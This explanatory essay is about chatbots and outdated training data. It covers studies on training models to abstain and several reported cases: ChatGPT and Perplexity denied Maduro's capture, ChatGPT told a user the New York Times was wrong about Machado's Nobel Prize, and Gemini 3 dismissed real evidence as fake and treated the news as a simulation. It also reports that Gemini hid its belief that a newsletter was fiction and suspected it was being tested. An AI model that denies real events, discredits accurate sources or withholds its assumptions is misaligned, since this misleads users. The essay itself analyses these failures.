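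The training made a model with 1.5 billion parameters recognise 20% more of the unanswerable questions than imitation alone did. The model also beat GPT-4o's overall accuracy by 3.5 and 5.8 percentage points on two versions of the test. But Zhou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, like imitation, risked making models overconfident, and that there was a trade-off between overall accuracy and abstention.

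The questions came with a passage containing the relevant history, so the model could check whether anyone was married to Karina in 1966. It had to notice a gap in that passage, not a change since its own cutoff. "No Answer" also has a different meaning from "I don't know". It would be the wrong response to a question about who runs Lind's company, because somebody does, whether or not the model knows who.

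### Declining more or choosing better

A model that abstains more usually also gives fewer correct answers. Zheng and colleagues measured both after inserting 150 facts into Llama 3.1 8B, with the event data and the general data in different orders:

| Order of training | Right answers about inserted events | Abstained on unknown ones |
|---|---|---|
| Switching at every step | 89.5% | 2.9% |
| Event data first, then general data | 85.5% | 70.0% |
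| Switching about every 100 steps | 77.9% | 82.9% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives an abstention rate of 82.9% for what seems to be the middle row's model. If that figure is right, going from the middle row to the last row reduces correct answers without increasing abstention. All the abstention percentages at this size are multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the test had only 70 questions.

In another experiment, raising the share of abstention examples in the training data from 10% to 50% increased abstention by nearly 53% and reduced accuracy by 6.2%. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but the right balance depends on how many of a user's questions the model can answer.

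SEAT offers the best evidence of an improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The models abstained on at least 95% of the questions about invented things and still recalled 99% of the well-known facts in a separate test, so they weren't declining everything. But they already abstained on such questions before the fine-tuning, and SEAT preserved that ability. Telling invented things from well-known facts is also much easier than telling current answers from outdated ones. In the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, which used real new items, none of the three models fine-tuned to abstain had a clearly better trade-off than ordinary models.

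When facts may have changed, training a model to say it does not know makes its remaining answers more reliable only if it withholds wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about officeholders and 70 of its answers are still correct. If training makes it decline a random half of the questions, it avoids 15 wrong answers on average but loses 35 right ones, and its remaining answers are still 70% correct.

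Now suppose that 50 of the offices change hands slowly, so 45 of those answers are still correct, but only 25 of the 50 answers about the other offices are. A model that has learned this difference can decline to answer questions about the second group. It then avoids 25 wrong answers, loses only 25 right ones, and is right 90% of the time when it answers. R-Tuning with an up-to-date key could in principle teach the difference, because more of the training texts about fast-changing offices would end with "I am unsure". But Zhang and colleagues built R-Tuning to find gaps in what a model had learned, and their main experiments don't test it on answers that have gone out of date.

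## Failures observed in chatbots in use

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model a prepared list of questions. For the chatbots people use, the developer adds a system prompt, usually lets the model search the web, and runs software that decides when to search. When all of this works, the chatbot gives an up-to-date answer to a question about yesterday's news. Journalists and users have published several cases in which it didn't work, and the chatbot denied a real event, then defended the denial.

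### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, describes the test. ChatGPT, whose model had a training cutoff of September 2024, about 15 months earlier, replied "That didn't happen" and stated that the US had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, a search product built on language models, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom WIRED asked to explain the results, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

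Both replies are premise denials, and both gave the user reasons to distrust real news. ChatGPT's reply attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity's reply suggested that any such claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

CJR seems too generous in calling Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it mentions late 2025. The date may excuse the statement about who was president, but the reply also stated, without any date, that there had been no invasion. The phrase "credible reporting" also implies that Perplexity had checked the news, and accurate reports were already available.

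Other people soon repeated the test, including Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet:

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, hours after the capture | Denied it | Denied it | No such error |
| Marcus, a couple of hours later | No such error | Not reported | Not reported |
| CJR, January 5 | Correct, after a search | Not reported | Not reported |
| Republic World, January 5 | Treated it as speculative | Confirmed it | Confirmed it |

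### Old data or a missing search

CJR attributes the wrong answers to inconsistent decisions about when to search the web, while WIRED described them as "expected behavior" because a model's knowledge ends at its cutoff. On January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. If the cutoff were the real limit, it would have kept giving the same outdated answer, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

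Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Automated routing systems decide when to search based on signals from the prompt and its context, and the companies don't disclose how these decisions are made. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system devoted fewer resources to the question and may have answered from old data.

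Marcus suspects instead that OpenAI patched this particular problem within hours. The only evidence he gives is the timing, and the routing system could have changed its decision without a patch, for instance because there were more news stories to find. Republic World's result also counts against a complete fix, since ChatGPT still treated the capture as speculative on the same day that it answered CJR correctly. ChatGPT would give inconsistent answers like these if it ran a search for some users' questions and not for others'.

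WIRED and CJR each explain only part of the failure. The cutoff explains why the model lacked the news, and the routing explains why nothing supplied it. Neither explains why the model replied "That didn't happen" instead of "I have no record of that", which would have been true. Many models decline to answer questions about news dated after their cutoff, so a model can fail to search without denying the event.

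Overconfidence may also have contributed to the failure to search. CJR mentions that a model might wrongly treat its training data as enough to answer a question. If the system searches only when the model's confidence is low, it would look up obscure birthplaces but not who is president of Venezuela.

### Who should bear the responsibility

WIRED advised readers to remember that chatbots are likely to be "stuck in the past". CJR objects that this leaves users to anticipate whether a chatbot will search the web, a decision they can neither see nor control. Perplexity promises content "sourced from the Web in real time", and OpenAI's marketing says that ChatGPT will choose to search based on the question. CJR argues that a product advertised as having live search is defective if it doesn't search when asked a plain question about current events.

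Two of the chatbots in WIRED's test didn't make the error, and ChatGPT got the answer right when it searched, so a product built on a model with old data can handle breaking news. The tests therefore support a narrower claim than Marcus's conclusion that language models are unreliable whenever something new happens and that businesses shouldn't trust them.

Companies have a partial defence, because searching is costly and nobody expects a chatbot to search the web before every reply. But a chatbot can easily say that it hasn't checked. Users can reasonably be expected to know that software is sometimes out of date, but less so to distrust a chatbot when it says that the news supports its answer.

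### Evidence that the model rejects

In the Maduro case, a user could at least suspect that the news was too recent. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes an exchange with ChatGPT 5.2 about an older event. Earp had read in the *New York Times* that Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and asked ChatGPT why.

ChatGPT replied that she hadn't, but that she had won the Sakharov Prize, a human rights award from the European Parliament, and that people often loosely call this a peace prize. When Earp pasted in the sentence from the newspaper, ChatGPT replied that the *New York Times* was wrong, had perhaps confused the two prizes, and should correct the error because it misled readers. Earp remembered the headlines from 2025 but began to wonder whether both that memory and the newspaper were wrong.

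The denial was outdated, since it had been true until the Nobel committee announced the 2025 prize. Machado did win the Sakharov Prize in 2024, together with Edmundo González Urrutia. This made the denial more persuasive because it seemed to explain how a newspaper could have made the supposed mistake.

The two-worlds argument doesn't excuse this error, because the user supplied the missing fact and a source. ChatGPT could reasonably have doubted it, since newspapers make mistakes and users can invent quotations, but it had no good reason to be certain that the newspaper was wrong.

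### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy had a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3 about the date in November 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a post about the model's release, quotes his account. Gemini denied that the year was 2025 and repeatedly suggested that he was tricking it. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it replied that they were AI-generated and pointed to details in real Wikipedia entries and image thumbnails as "dead giveaways". Karpathy then noticed that he hadn't turned on the search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and agreed that he was right.

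According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Gemini 3's training data ran through 2024. Karpathy also thinks he had an earlier version with a "stale" system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, it may have made the model more resistant to accepting that the year was 2025.

Bayes' rule shows how a wrong starting assumption can make real evidence look fake. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by a number that measures how strongly the evidence favours one side:

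$$\frac{P(2025 \mid E)}{P(\text{not } 2025 \mid E)} = \frac{P(2025)}{P(\text{not } 2025)} \times \frac{P(E \mid 2025)}{P(E \mid \text{not } 2025)}$$

Here *E* is the evidence, such as an article dated 2025. Suppose a model starts with a 0.1% probability that the year is 2025, and that a user is 50 times as likely to show it such an article if the year really is 2025. The odds become (1/999) × 50, or about 0.05, which is a probability of about 5%. The model would still classify the article as probably fake. More articles from the same user add little, because a user who forged one could have forged the others too. Search results are harder for a user to forge. If they were 100,000 times as likely to appear in 2025, they would raise the probability from 0.1% to 99%.

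With these numbers, the mistake lies in the 0.1%. A developer always finishes collecting training data before it releases the model. Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, so no member of the public could have used it in 2024. A model that started with a 90% probability that its data was out of date would reach 99.8% after the first article. (The numbers are only illustrative, and nothing in Karpathy's account shows that Gemini calculates anything like this.)

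Gemini 3 was also unusually likely to answer ordinary factual questions wrongly instead of declining to answer. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports its results on AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right, the best result at the time. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. It therefore declined only about 6% of all the questions.

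### Real events treated as fiction

Giving Gemini 3 the right date didn't always solve the problem. The same post quotes Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI and asked the model to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, but the model's reasoning, which Google shows users in lightly summarised form, treated this date as in the future. It also treated GPT-5, a real model, as part of an imagined scenario and concluded that the newsletter was fiction. Gemini then returned the edits Blair had asked for, with no hint that it had taken the newsletter for fiction.

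*Gemini's hypothetical present* describes the same behaviour in February 2026, this time with search results available. When asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had described the news pages it found as looking like satire or an alternate reality because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. For another question, it called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and planned to answer as if they were real, with a disclaimer only if necessary.

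According to the post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. Search therefore corrected its answers without correcting its apparent assumption about the date. This is wasteful, since the model spends time building a hypothetical world around ordinary news. When asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini assumed in its reasoning that the user wanted a forecast "framed as 'current news'". A model that makes this assumption could also present invented events as real.

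Old training data may not be the only cause. Blair speculates that Google trained Gemini too heavily on evaluations, so the model tends to treat any conversation as a test. She reports that it often gave a probability above 99% that it was in a simulated environment. A commenter on the February post wondered whether training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents had made it suspicious of surprising text. Nobody has tested either idea on Gemini 3, and either could be true alongside the simpler explanation that its training data ended in 2024.

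Another commenter suggested telling models during training that they will one day find the news as surprising as a person would after months in a cave.

### How common such failures are

These cases show that the failure occurs in products that millions of people use, and that it can continue after several corrections. They are weak evidence of how often it occurs, because people publish striking failures and ignore routine correct answers. If a chatbot received a million questions about Maduro's capture and denied it in only 0.1% of its replies, a thousand people could still post screenshots of the denial.

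The companies also change their products without notice, so nobody can rerun WIRED's test under the same conditions.

Such denials may become rarer as chatbots search more. In Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test, a single search more than halved premise denials, although the pages in the test never contained the answer. A live search will often find it. But the researchers supplied the search results, so the test doesn't measure how often a commercial chatbot chooses to search.

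The problem persisted into spring. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a conversation in which a chatbot insisted that Maduro was in Caracas and still president. The post was published in April, three months after his capture. This is one more case, chosen because it went badly, so it can't show whether the failure had become more or less frequent since January.

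### Instructions about the date and the cutoff

Developers try to prevent these failures partly through the system prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the prompt that took effect on September 1, 2026. It includes the current date, a reliable knowledge cutoff of the end of June 2026, and an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from today. The instruction is much like the commenter's idea about the cave.

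The prompt has separate rules for different kinds of question. For facts such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If Mara Lind's company had been in the news before June, Claude should name her with the same warning. If a user mentions an event from after June that Claude can't look up, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it. A model that followed this rule would not have told WIRED that the capture didn't happen.

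Ding and colleagues' results suggest that an explicit rule like this works better than simply stating a date. The rule still depends on the model recognising when a fact could have changed, and the page has no figures on how well Claude follows it. The prompt also calls for brief disclaimers, so a user may get the outdated name with only a few words of warning.

Anthropic sometimes adds notices about particular events to Claude's prompts. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these prompts, quotes one from Claude Opus 5. According to the notice, Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models on June 12, 2026, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The notice also states that these events happened after Claude's training data ended, and that Claude should not deny them and should look for newer information when it can search.

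An earlier notice in Claude 4.6's prompt stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. The cutoff can't be the whole reason, because Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.6, seven months after the inauguration. The older text about 2020 may have outweighed the newer text, or Anthropic may have kept the notice from an earlier model's prompt. Anthropic dropped the notice in Claude 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026.

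Such notices work only for events that someone at the company expects users to ask about. Marcus dismisses such fixes as "band-aids" that companies must apply endlessly. His criticism is fair for notices, but the general rule against confirming or denying later events doesn't need to be rewritten each time something happens.

### More recent cutoffs and rules for searching

Newer training data also reduces the number of outdated answers, but it doesn't make the model any better at recognising them. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026, for that model, and Google DeepMind's stated cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash is March 2026. If offices like Lind's change hands once every five years on average, about 8% of them would do so in the five months from the end of June to early December, and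 22% in the 15 months between ChatGPT's cutoff and Maduro's capture.

The rules for when to search are harder to examine because Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts it uses in chats with web search turned on. Its *System prompts* states that it publishes only one version of each current model's prompt, which it uses in some chats with search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about the missing parts, and it replied that its full prompt included separate blocks for individual tools, one of them with guidelines for web search. This is the model's own description, but it fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

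The published prompts also apply only to Anthropic's own apps. Developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) may have to supply the date themselves. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users tested the Gemini API and concluded that it doesn't supply the date.

Leaving out the current date can affect a model's searches as well as its answers from memory. In another thread, *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a user complained that Gemini 2.5 kept returning web results from 2024, and another participant recommended putting the current date and time in the system instructions. The thread doesn't establish the cause, but the model may have assumed the year was 2024 and put "2024" in its search queries, which would lead it to old pages that seem to confirm its outdated answer.
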